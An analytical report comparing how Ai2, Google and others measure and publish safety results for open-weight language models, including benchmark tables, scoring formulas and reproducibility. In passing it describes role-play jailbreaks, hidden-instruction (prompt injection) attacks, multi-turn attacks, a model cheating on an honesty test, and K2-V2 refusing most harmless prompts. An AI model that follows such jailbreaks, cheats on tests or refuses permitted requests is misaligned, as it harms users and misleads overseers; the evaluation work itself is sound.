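Ai2's most detailed safety results are for Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, from late 2025. It announced no new instruction-tuned Olmo between August and November 2026. Its newest language models, the five Olmicro models introduced on 30 November 2026, are base models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The scores in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* come from OlmoBaseEval, which covers multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension, maths and coding.

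### From the first OLMo to Olmo 3.1

Ai2's February 2024 report on the first OLMo included toxicity and truthfulness scores. Ai2 introduced its current safety suite with Tülu 3 later that year. For Tülu 3, Ai2 tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on its own data and published the data and code. Tülu 3 is not a fully open model, because Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, combined six safety tests into one average, on which higher is better. They also tested Meta's own tuned versions of the same base models:

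| Size | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1, tuned by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| 70B | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| 405B | 86.7 | 86.8 |

Each pair starts from the same base model, so the differences come from the tuning. Ai2's tuning gave scores 10 to 12 points higher at the two smaller sizes and made no difference at the largest. Lambert and colleagues also measured 72.2 for DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek had published no safety section.

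Ai2 used the same six tests for OLMo 2. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) retested two of the OLMo 2 models in *Olmo 3*. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.1, and the 32-billion-parameter model, which Ai2 (2025) released in March 2025, scored 84.2. The comparable Olmo 3 Instruct models, which answer without reasoning at length first, scored 87.6 and 89.5. The newer 7B model scored slightly lower than its predecessor, mostly because its score on one jailbreak test, Do-Anything-Now, fell from 92.0 to 75.2.

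Scores from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 reports may not be strictly comparable because Ai2 changed some of its test settings. But Qwen2.5 7B averaged 75.0 in the Tülu 3 report and 73.4 in the Olmo 3 report, so the changes probably had little effect.

Ai2, like other developers, no longer includes truthfulness in its safety results. Lambert and colleagues listed TruthfulQA under knowledge, and Ai2 left it out of the Olmo 3 suite. Ai2 added SimpleQA to that suite, but mainly to test how well the model uses search tools. Olmo 3 7B Instruct answered 3.3% of a sample of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory and 79.2% with web search.

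### The six tests and their judge

| Test | Prompts | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 harmful requests | A safe answer |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful requests inside a role-play jailbreak | A refusal |
| TrustLLM | 400 harmful requests using 13 jailbreak methods | A refusal |
| WildGuardTest | 749 adversarial prompts, some from real conversations | A safe answer |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all worded like jailbreaks | Refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones |
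| XSTest | 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts | Refusing the unsafe ones and answering the safe ones |

In a Do-Anything-Now prompt, the user tells the model to play an AI that has no rules. Ai2's version of the test takes its harmful requests from HarmBench, so HarmBench affects two of the six scores.

WildGuard, a classifier developed at Ai2, scores the answers in all six tests. It labels whether an answer is harmful and, separately, whether it is a refusal. Ai2 uses the harm label for HarmBench and WildGuardTest and the refusal label for the other four. A model that responded to a jailbreak with harmless nonsense would pass HarmBench but fail Do-Anything-Now.

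The choice of label also affects how well the suite detects over-refusal. Ettinger and colleagues write that WildGuardTest captures whether a model responds appropriately to both benign and harmful prompts. But a refusal is almost always a safe answer, so this test can't penalise a model for refusing a harmless prompt.

The Olmo 3 Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Ai2 removes this reasoning before scoring. A model that described something dangerous in its reasoning and then refused would still pass, even though anyone running the downloaded weights can read the reasoning.

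The average gives each test the same weight, and WildJailbreak enters as the mean of its harmful and harmless halves. If $D$, $H$, $T$, $G$ and $X$ are the scores for Do-Anything-Now, HarmBench, TrustLLM, WildGuardTest and XSTest, and $W_h$ and $W_b$ are the scores for WildJailbreak's harmful and benign halves, then

$$\text{safety average} = \frac{1}{6}\left(D + H + T + G + X + \frac{W_h + W_b}{2}\right)$$

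This is a macro average, so a test's weight doesn't depend on how many prompts it has. One Do-Anything-Now prompt affects the result about 13 times as much as one harmful WildJailbreak prompt. The formula reproduces Ai2's published averages, so anyone can recalculate them with different weights.

### Olmo 3's full safety table

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think in three stages after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning (RL), it receives rewards for answers that pass a check or score well with a judge. Ai2 produced Olmo 3.1 Think by running the RL stage for longer.

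These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model. The first four columns are versions of Olmo, and the rest are other developers' models. "R1 32B" is a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and K2-V2 is a fully open model from the LLM360 project. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Test | Olmo after SFT | Olmo after DPO | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | K2-V2 70B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 VL 32B | R1 32B |
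|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Anything-Now | 16.7 | 15.6 | 20.2 | 54.7 | 100.0 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 46.0 |
| HarmBench | 66.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 89.7 | 99.7 | 67.3 | 75.2 | 64.0 |
| TrustLLM | 68.3 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 91.4 | 60.7 | 75.6 | 55.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 | 99.6 | 12.6 | 47.0 | 13.7 |
| WildJailbreak, benign | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 | 5.7 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
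| WildGuardTest | 86.3 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 81.3 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| XSTest | 93.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 93.4 | 78.1 |
| **Average of the six tests** | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 82.7 | 63.6 |
| BBQ accuracy | 90.6 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| BBQ bias, ambiguous | 6.9 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| BBQ bias, unambiguous | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
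| StrongREJECT | 75.9 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 79.1 |
| ToxiGen | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| WMDP | 40.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 32.7 | 35.6 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

Higher is better in every row except the two for BBQ bias, where the best score is zero. For WMDP, Ai2 reports the share of questions the model got wrong, on the view that hazardous knowledge makes a model less safe. Olmo 3.1 Think's score of 32.7 therefore means it answered 67.3% correctly. Corrected for guessing, its accuracy was about 56%, and Qwen3 32B's was about 68%. This is some evidence that Olmo 3 added little hazardous knowledge to what people could already download.

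The WMDP score has two weaknesses. Ai2 counts an answer as correct only if the model states it in the required format, so a model that formats its answers badly looks safer. Ai2 also combines biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in one score. More than half of the full question set is about cybersecurity, so readers can't tell from the score how much the model knows about biological weapons.

The four tests listed below the average were not in the Tülu 3 suite, which had no held-out safety tests. While training Olmo 3, Ai2 checked the model on the six main tests but held these four back, so they help show whether it tuned the model too closely to the other six.

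StrongREJECT is the most useful of the four for this purpose. It contains 2,294 prompts using 37 jailbreak techniques, as well as some without a jailbreak. A different classifier rates how harmful each answer is. Olmo's score rose from 80.8 to 90.5 between versions 3 and 3.1, which supports the large improvement in the main average. ToxiGen is much less informative because seven of the eight columns show a perfect score.

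BBQ results worsened between Olmo 3 and 3.1, even though the safety average rose by almost 15 points. Accuracy fell from 88.2 to 85.5 and bias on ambiguous questions rose from 9.2 to 12.3, the worst result in the table on both measures. The safety average doesn't include BBQ, so it doesn't reflect the increase in bias.

Ai2's tables also include safety scores for models whose developers published few. Gemma 3 27B had an average safety score of 68.8. It answered 99.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts but refused only 17.4% of the harmful ones. Qwen3 32B averaged 69.0 when it reasoned before answering and 81.6 with reasoning switched off. Both scores come from the same weights, so a safety score for Qwen3 is hard to interpret unless the tester states which mode was on.

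### A worked example of the average

K2-V2 has the highest safety average in the table, at 88.5. It gave safe answers to 99.7% of HarmBench's harmful requests. But it answered only 5.7% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts and refused the rest.

The harmless half of WildJailbreak counts for half of one test out of six, or a twelfth of the average. Refusing 94.3% of those prompts therefore cost K2-V2 only $94.3/12 \approx 7.9$ points. This table compares it with Olmo 3.1 Think and with an invented model that refuses everything:

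| Measure | K2-V2 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five scores without separate credit for answering harmless prompts | 98.0 | 79.9 | 100.0 |
| XSTest, safe and unsafe prompts together | 87.9 | 91.8 | 44.4 |
| WildJailbreak, benign | 5.7 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| Ai2's safety average | 88.5 | 83.6 | 82.4 |

The invented model scores 44.4 on XSTest because it handles only the 200 unsafe prompts out of 450 correctly. Its average of 82.4 would be higher than five of the eight averages in Ai2's table, including those of Olmo 3 Think and Qwen3 32B. Harmless prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak account for only about 18% of the average, so a model can lose all of those points and still score well.

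K2-V2 got 87.9% of XSTest right, so even if all its mistakes were refusals of safe prompts, it refused at most 22% of those prompts. It seems to wrongly refuse harmless requests that are worded like jailbreaks, such as elaborate role-play. Someone who asks short, plain questions might rarely notice these refusals, but a novelist who sets up long fictional scenes probably would.

The ranking also depends on how the average weights WildJailbreak. If Ai2 had counted the benchmark's two halves as separate tests, making seven in all, K2-V2 and Olmo 3.1 Think would have tied at 83.4. Neither way of averaging is clearly right. Ai2 could avoid the choice by publishing one figure for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. Readers can calculate both figures for WildJailbreak from Ai2's detailed tables, but not for XSTest, for which Ai2 gives only the combined accuracy.

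### What the safety data and training stages did

Safety examples are a small part of Olmo 3's training data. They come from three datasets: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

| Model and stage | Safety prompts | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 32B Think, SFT | 86,224 | 3.8% |
| Think, DPO | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Instruct, SFT | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| Think and Instruct, RL | No separate category | – |

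Ettinger and colleagues tested how each kind of training data affected the model's other skills. Adding safety data to a small SFT mix raised the average score on those skills from 39.2 to 40.9 for a Think model, but lowered it from 29.0 to 27.0 for an Instruct model. Removing safety data from a DPO mix lowered the average from 54.3 to 51.0. Safety data therefore did not consistently lower scores on other skills. None of these comparisons includes a safety score, so they don't show how much the data improved safety.

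The scores after each stage of training give a better idea:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8, then 83.6 in version 3.1 |

In the models that answer directly, the safety average was already high after SFT and changed little afterwards, but a small change in the average can hide a large change in behaviour. During DPO, the 32B Instruct model's average fell by only about three points, even though the model became much more likely to answer both harmful and harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Its score on the harmful prompts fell from 83.5 to 51.5, while its score on the harmless ones rose from 86.9 to 99.6.

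How Ai2 built its preference pairs may explain this. In many pairs, the "better" answer came from Qwen3 32B and the "worse" one from a much smaller Qwen3 model. The larger model usually writes better answers, but it is not necessarily safer. With reasoning switched off, as it was when Ai2 generated these answers, Qwen3 32B refused only 25.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. Some of the preferred answers to safety prompts could therefore have been harmful.

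The Think models started from a much lower level. Ai2 reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3 but had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning and answers. Ai2 filtered out examples with faults such as unfinished answers, repetition and Chinese text, which removed less than 1% of the WildJailbreak examples. None of the filters Ai2 lists checks whether R1's answers to those examples were safe. After SFT, the 32B model averaged 64.8, close to the 63.6 of the smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Both models may have learned R1's willingness to answer harmful requests along with its way of reasoning.

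Ai2 then trained Instruct from the SFT version of the Think model. Another round of SFT, with different answers and no written reasoning, raised the 32B model's average from 64.8 to 92.1. Better safety answers probably account for only part of this gain, because Qwen3 32B gained more than 12 points just from having its reasoning switched off.

The rise from 68.8 to 83.6 between Olmo 3 and 3.1 is harder to explain. Ai2 extended RL from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same prompts, which cover maths, coding, following instructions and general chat. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's training data, which included safety examples, so the model may have earned rewards for refusing. In discussing the new version, Ettinger and colleagues don't mention this gain, but describe others in maths, reasoning and following instructions, and write that most other benchmarks remained largely unchanged.

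The new version refused 71.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, up from 25.6%, but it also refused 7.7% of the harmless ones, up from 0.3%. That tradeoff seems reasonable, at least for a model that strangers will use.

### What outsiders can rerun or trace

| What Ai2 publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Safety prompts and answers used in training | Read what Ai2 taught the model to refuse, and search for prompts that resemble the tests |
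| Versions of the model after SFT, DPO and RL | Repeat the safety tests at each stage |
| Evaluation code (OLMES) | Rerun the tests with the same settings, or replace the judge |
| Pretraining data | Look for the source of a false or hateful statement |
| Training code and logs | Retrain a model with more, fewer or different safety examples |

Much of the analysis above would be impossible for Gemma 4 or Qwen3. With Olmo, an outsider can find out that R1 wrote the safety answers, read them and check how many are harmful. If the data turned out to be the problem, they could replace the answers and retrain the model. Lambert and colleagues released the same kinds of material for Tülu 3, apart from the pretraining data, and Ai2 offers the data, training code and evaluation code for OLMo 2.

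Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" in its *Olmo 3* launch post. Its tool for this, OlmoTrace, finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. This is useful for investigating a specific claim or insult. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the statement from that passage, and the tool can't find the source of an idea the model has paraphrased.

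Repeating the tests is much cheaper than repeating the training. Ai2 estimates that training the 32B Think model took 56 days on up to 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at its assumed price. But fine-tuning the 7B Instruct model took only 8 to 64 processors, so a university group could test the effect of fine-tuning on different safety examples. The Olmicro models are even cheaper to train. Ai2 can pretrain the smallest in about a day on one server with eight processors. It has also released 1,707 intermediate versions of the five Olmicro models, which researchers could use to study when a model begins to produce toxic text or stereotypes.

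Ai2 says outsiders have already found problems this way, including unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge. This is Ai2's own account, but anyone can use the same method to look for problems, including ones that would reflect badly on Ai2.

### Related prompts, a related judge and missing tests

Two of the six main tests come from the same datasets as Olmo's safety training data. Ai2 trained the 32B Think model on 40,002 prompts from WildJailbreak and 36,673 from WildGuardMix, then tested it on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Ai2 searched for shared sequences of eight tokens and removed training examples that overlapped heavily with the tests. This search finds copied prompts but not new ones written in the same style, so Olmo was still trained on the kinds of jailbreak in these tests.

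The scores suggest that this helped. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct refused 60.5% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 25.7% for Qwen3 32B without reasoning. On StrongREJECT, which Ai2 had held back, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 91.7 and 86.9. The two tests measure different things, so some of the difference between the gaps may have other causes.

Olmo would still lead without the two related tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Its average would be 89.9 and Qwen3's 84.3, which would reduce the gap from about eight points to about 5.6. Its lead over Qwen3 VL 32B, the best other model in that comparison, would shrink from 3.7 points to 2.0.

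The judge and the models also share a source of training data. Ai2 trained WildGuard on the training part of WildGuardMix and used prompts from the same dataset to train Olmo. If WildGuardMix omits some kind of harm, Olmo may not learn to refuse it and WildGuard may not detect it. StrongREJECT again provides a partial check, because other researchers developed its classifier. Anyone who distrusts WildGuard can also regenerate Olmo's answers and score them with another judge.

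Ai2's ten safety benchmarks evaluate the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts. They include no uplift study, and WMDP is the only test of hazardous knowledge. These tests may be enough for a model that has less knowledge than Qwen3, but they would not be enough if Ai2 released one of the strongest open-weight models.

The lack of a tampering evaluation is harder to justify. Someone who wants an Olmo model that doesn't refuse harmful requests can start from the published base model and repeat Ai2's training without the 86,000 safety examples. Ai2 has even released models that skipped SFT, the "RL-Zero" models, which it trained directly from the 7B base model so that researchers could study reinforcement learning. It left these models out of its safety tables. Running the existing tests on them would have taken little effort and given readers a first estimate of how Olmo behaves without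 its main safety training.

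## How the results are presented

Ai2 publishes enough scores for readers to recalculate its safety average and see how the individual results differ. Google publishes much less detail for Gemma, and its content-safety reporting has become less specific since the first release in 2024.

### From scores to "minimal policy violations"

| Release | Policy violations | Human comparison on safety prompts | Public safety benchmarks |
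|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | "Within acceptable thresholds" | 63.5% win rate against Mistral 7B, with an interval | Ten scores |
| Gemma 2 | "Significantly lower overall" | 55% to 57.8% win rate against GPT-4o, no interval | Nine scores |
| Gemma 3 | "Significantly low overall" | None | None in the safety section |
| Gemma 4 | "Minimal" | None | None |

Google never gives a number for Gemma's policy violations in these documents. On the *Model Page* for the first Gemma, Google wrote that results for child safety, content safety and other areas met internal thresholds, but it didn't state the thresholds. It published benchmark scores alongside that claim.

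It also published a human comparison in *Gemma*. Raters compared answers from Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B to about 400 safety prompts. Gemma's answer won 51.5% of the comparisons, tied 23.9% and lost 24.6%. Google counted each tie as half a win:

$$51.5\% + \frac{23.9\%}{2} \approx 63.5\%$$

The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have moved the result, ran from 60.7% to 66.1%.

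Google says it measured violations for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 by writing a large number of synthetic adversarial queries and having human raters decide whether each answer broke a policy. For Gemma 4, it mentions only "automated and human evaluations".

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also gives no violation rate, prompt count or description of the judge for safety evaluations. Google does publish this kind of detail for other evaluations in the report, including a margin of error of 8 points for the largest model's human preference rating, two image resolutions for the vision tests, and the thinking mode for the capability benchmarks.

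The number of safety terms in a model card is a poor guide to how much evidence it contains. Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models and found more of them in Google's and Meta's cards than in Qwen's. Gemma 4's card lists five kinds of harmful content, which would raise its keyword count, but it has no figures for any of them.

### Relative and absolute claims

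Google claims "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, and Meta reports percentage changes for Llama Guard. These relative results can show progress, but without a starting rate, readers can't tell from them whether a model is safe enough to use.

"Minimal" is an absolute claim, but without a number it could describe 0.1% or 3%. Google says Gemma 4 keeps unjustified refusals "low" but doesn't say whether they fell, so the rate could have risen since Gemma 3. Readers therefore can't rule out that some of the safety improvement came from refusing more requests of every kind.

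Comparing generations also requires scoring them against the same policy. Google's list of prohibited content for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 included harmful disclosure of personal information and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The Gemma 4 list includes neither. If Google had scored each generation against its own list, the newer model would have had fewer ways to fail. Google more likely applied one policy to all generations, but it doesn't state this.

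### Private prompts

Without the prompts, readers can't judge how hard the test was. Google called Gemma 3's violation rate "significantly low", yet Gemma 3 27B refused only 17.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts in Ai2's tests. Both results could be correct, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and Google's synthetic queries may have been much easier to recognise as harmful than Ai2's jailbreaks.

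Public benchmarks also make it harder to present only good news. Google reported that Gemma 2 broke its policies less often than before, but the model's average toxicity scores on public benchmarks rose slightly. The two results don't conflict, because the tests measure different things, but readers could see that the improvement didn't extend to every measure. They can't check this for Gemma 4.

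### Named comparators

A model's safety win rate can look good or bad depending on which model it is compared with. Gemma 1.1 7B had a 63.5% win rate on safety against Mistral 7B, but 42.8% against GPT-4o in Google's Gemma 2 report. Mistral had described its early models as having no moderation, so Mistral 7B was a fairly weak baseline for safety.

Google named the exact version of GPT-4o and compared both generations of Gemma against it, which makes progress easy to see. Gemma 2 2B reached 57.5%, almost 15 points above the older and larger Gemma 1.1 7B. When a developer doesn't name the comparison model, as in Meta's safety charts for Llama 3, readers can't tell whether the developer's model beat a strong competitor or a weak one.

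Google compares Gemma 4 with Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n, a version for phones and other small devices, but doesn't match the models by size. The smallest Gemma 4 model has 2.3 billion effective parameters and the largest Gemma 3 has 27 billion, so "outperform" could describe quite different comparisons. Readers also can't tell how Gemma 4 compares with Qwen, Llama or any other model they might choose instead.

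A win rate, even against a named opponent, doesn't measure how often either model broke a policy. Raters choose the better of two answers, so a model can win when both are safe or when both are harmful. Gemma's 63.5% win rate means only that raters usually preferred its answers to Mistral's.

### The model alone or with filters

Google DeepMind states in the Gemma 4 model card that it ran all safety testing without filters, so the results apply to the model people download. This is the clearest part of its reporting on the model.

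Readers can't tell whether a low rate of unsafe responses depends on a filter they won't have unless the developer states that it tested without filters, as Google does, or reports results with and without them, as DeepSeek does for R1. Google's statement still doesn't rule out a system prompt with instructions to behave safely.

### One score or a breakdown

Google's single claim of minimal violations covers text and image inputs, all five model sizes and five kinds of prohibited content, which makes 50 combinations. Google must have some separate results, since it claims an improvement in every category, but it doesn't publish them.

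A single figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a tester divides 400 prompts equally among the five kinds of content, and the model gives four harmful answers, all to prompts about dangerous activities. Its overall violation rate is 1%, but its rate for dangerous content is 5%. Averaging several benchmarks causes a similar problem, as with K2-V2's high score in Ai2's table.

A breakdown would also show what the tests didn't cover. Three of the five Gemma 4 models accept spoken input, but Google's summary mentions only text and images, so a reader can't tell whether a harmful request gets the same response when spoken. The card also claims ready-made support for more than 35 languages but doesn't report safety results by language.

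### How uncertain is a low rate?

Even an exact violation rate can mislead if the test was small. Let $k$ be the number of violations among $n$ prompts, and let $\hat p = k/n$. A standard 95% interval for the true rate, which works well for small percentages, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With about 400 prompts, the size of Google's first safety comparison, invented results would have these intervals:

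| Violations | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 400 | 0% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 4 of 400 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| 8 of 400 | 2% | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| 40 of 4,000 | 1% | 0.7% to 1.4% |

A measured violation rate of 1% from 400 prompts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 2.5%. Even if a category of 80 prompts produces no violations, its true rate could be as high as 4.6%, so developers need many more prompts to publish a useful breakdown by category.

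Claims of improvement are weaker still. Suppose an older model breaks the policy eight times in 400 prompts and a newer one four times. The developer could report that violations had halved, but the difference is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Testing both models on the same prompts helps, but not enough here. Even if the newer model fixed four of the eight failures and added none, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

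These intervals reflect only the chance variation in which prompts the testers used. They leave out errors by the judge and differences between the test prompts and what real users ask. If the true violation rate were 1%, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would add about four violations to a 400-prompt test, doubling the measured rate to about 2%.

Google's published interval for Gemma 1.1 has a margin of about 2.7 points, while 400 independent ratings would give a margin of about 4. Google probably collected more than one rating per prompt, which reduces the noise from individual raters but doesn't make the prompts more varied.

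In the Gemma 2 report, Google gave margins of error for instruction following but not for safety. It concluded that Gemma 2 models of every size gave safer answers than GPT-4o. The 27B model's win rate was 55%. If Google used 400 prompts with one rating each, the confidence interval would run from about 50.4% to 59.6%, which only just supports the claim. The 2B model's slightly higher score would not show that it was safer than the 27B model.

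### Thinking mode and system prompt

Gemma 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers. Users turn this on with a marker at the start of the system prompt, and Google's example code leaves it off. Google doesn't say which mode it used for the safety tests. The mode could affect the results a good deal, since turning reasoning off raised Qwen3 32B's safety average by more than 12 points in Ai2's tests. Gemma 4 may behave differently, but readers can't assume that Google's results apply to the mode they use.

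The unreported thinking setting also makes the comparison with Gemma 3 harder to interpret, because Gemma 3 has no thinking mode. If Google tested Gemma 4 with thinking on, some of the improvement might disappear when users turn thinking off. Google also doesn't state whether the judge read the reasoning or only the final answer.

System prompts create a similar problem. The first Gemma models didn't accept them, so *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias* (2024) tested Gemma without one. Gemma's best results were on bias and jailbreak tasks, where it refused to answer most of the time. Gemma 4 accepts system prompts, which gives users a new way to make it safer or less safe. To let readers separate the model's behaviour from the effect of the instructions, Google's safety summary would need to include the system prompt it used or state that it used none.

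Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 for all uses of Gemma 4, but doesn't say whether the safety tests used it. At that temperature, a model may refuse a request one time and answer it the next, so readers also need to know how many answers Google collected for each prompt.

### Which omissions the reasons cover

Developers have two good reasons to keep safety prompts private. The first is that public prompts can end up in training data, and a model may then do well on the test without becoming safer in general. Google filters benchmark material out of Gemma's training data, but acknowledged with Gemma 3 that some risk of contamination always remains. The second is that a collection of working jailbreaks or realistic weapons questions could help an attacker.

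Neither reason covers most of what Google left out for Gemma 4:

| Omitted detail | Would publishing it contaminate the test? | Would it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of prompts | Yes | Yes, if it includes working jailbreaks |
| Violation and over-refusal rates | No | No |
| Number of prompts and margin of error | No | No |
| Type of judge | Slightly, if developers train models to satisfy it | Very little |
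| Thinking mode, system prompt and temperature | No | Very little |
| Rates by category | No | Slightly, by pointing to weak areas |

The concern that publishing category rates would help attackers is weak for an open-weight model, since they can download it and search for weak areas directly. The concern about disclosing judges applies mainly to a named classifier, which someone could train a model against. Google could describe its human raters' instructions and report how often the raters agreed without creating that risk.

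Meta's reason for not naming Llama 3's competitors doesn't apply here either, because Google's comparison for Gemma 4 involves only its own models.

A developer can also report results precisely without releasing its prompts. Google kept the first Gemma's safety prompts private but published their approximate number and a confidence interval.

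## Whether outsiders can reproduce the claims

Outsiders can't rerun the test behind Google's claim that Gemma 4 had "minimal" policy violations, because Google hasn't published the prompts or described the judge. Mistral's chart for Large 4 is easier to check because its prompts come from three public test sets. When outsiders can't repeat a developer's test, they can still run a different one on the same weights, as several groups have done. Their results often differ from the developer's and from each other's.

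### What a rerun needs

To fully check a safety score, an outsider needs the weights, the prompts, the judge, the settings (such as the system prompt and thinking mode), the code that turns labels into a score, and the model's raw answers. An outsider can rerun a test without the raw answers, but having them helps explain a different result. If a second judge scores the old answers differently, the difference comes from the judge. If the new answers differ from the old ones, the cause is probably the settings, the software or chance.

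Open weights supply only the first of the six items. The table covers one main safety test from each developer. "None found" means that the release documents don't appear to include the item, though the developer may have published it elsewhere.

| Test | Weights | Prompts | Judge | Settings | Scoring code | Raw answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 violation rates (Meta) | Yes | No | None found | Partly | None found | None found |
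| Gemma 4 policy violations (Google) | Yes | No | No | Partly | None found | None found |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Yes | No test | No test | No test | No test | No test |
| Large 4 cyber refusals (Mistral) | Yes | Yes | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek-R1 supplement (DeepSeek) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | None found | None found |
| Olmo 3 safety suite (Ai2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found |

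Meta and Google disclose some test settings. Meta separates results with and without Llama Guard, and Google states that it tested without filters. Outsiders can run the public benchmarks in DeepSeek's supplement but not its in-house tests. Of the six developers, only Ai2 has a main safety suite that outsiders can rerun, and they can use its released tools to generate new answers. Meta's automated hacking tests for Llama 3 are also public, but the prompts behind its violation rates are not.

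### Rerunning a test and testing the same property

A rerun uses the same prompts, judge and settings, so it can reveal a mistake or an undisclosed choice in the developer's work. A new test of the same property shows whether the developer's conclusion holds under other conditions. If a new test gives a worse score, the developer may still have reported its own result correctly, because the new prompts may be harder.

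None of the outside studies described below fully reruns a developer's safety test, but two comparisons come fairly close. Meta reported that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave toxic outputs for 0.00% of ToxiGen prompts. Hasan and Biswas used the same dataset with a different judge and found harmful answers to 0.03% of the toxic prompts, which supports Meta's figure.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco's study of eight open-weight models, provides the other comparison. OpenAI had reported refusal scores of 96.0% to 98.2% for gpt-oss-20b on its jailbreak tests. Cisco's single-prompt attacks succeeded 6.35% of the time, so the model resisted about 94% of them, and Chang and colleagues describe the two results as closely aligned. But attacks spread over several turns succeeded 39.66% of the time, more often than a reader of OpenAI's scores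 would have expected.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The newest large set of outside results is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in early December 2026. Gray Swan, an AI security company, also tests models privately for developers. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control.

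The tracker's front page gives no scores for open-weight models from the six developers. Its four newest reports all cover closed models, two of them from Google DeepMind. For one of these, Gemini 4 Neon, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of succeeding, and one for biological weapons has a 6.2% chance. Readers can't apply those figures to Gemma 4, even though Google claims to test both families with equal rigor, because the models have different weights and Google can add filters to Gemini.

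Open-weight models from other developers did badly. iAfrica reports that attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading compromised NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. NVIDIA helped to develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, so its model's poor result is some evidence that the partnership didn't lead to favourable treatment. Closed models didn't always do better. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs on a test of whether models complete tasks honestly.

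Gray Swan publishes its results for others to reuse but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't rerun its tests, just as they can't rerun Google's. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, gives the same reason for keeping test items private.

Publishing part of a test is a compromise between letting outsiders repeat it and keeping developers from training on it. For *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,010 adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime, and published 500 of them. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions for the judge and a harmless version that tests for over-refusal. If a model did much better on the public half than on the private one, its developer may have trained it on the published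 prompts.

### Outside tests of DeepSeek

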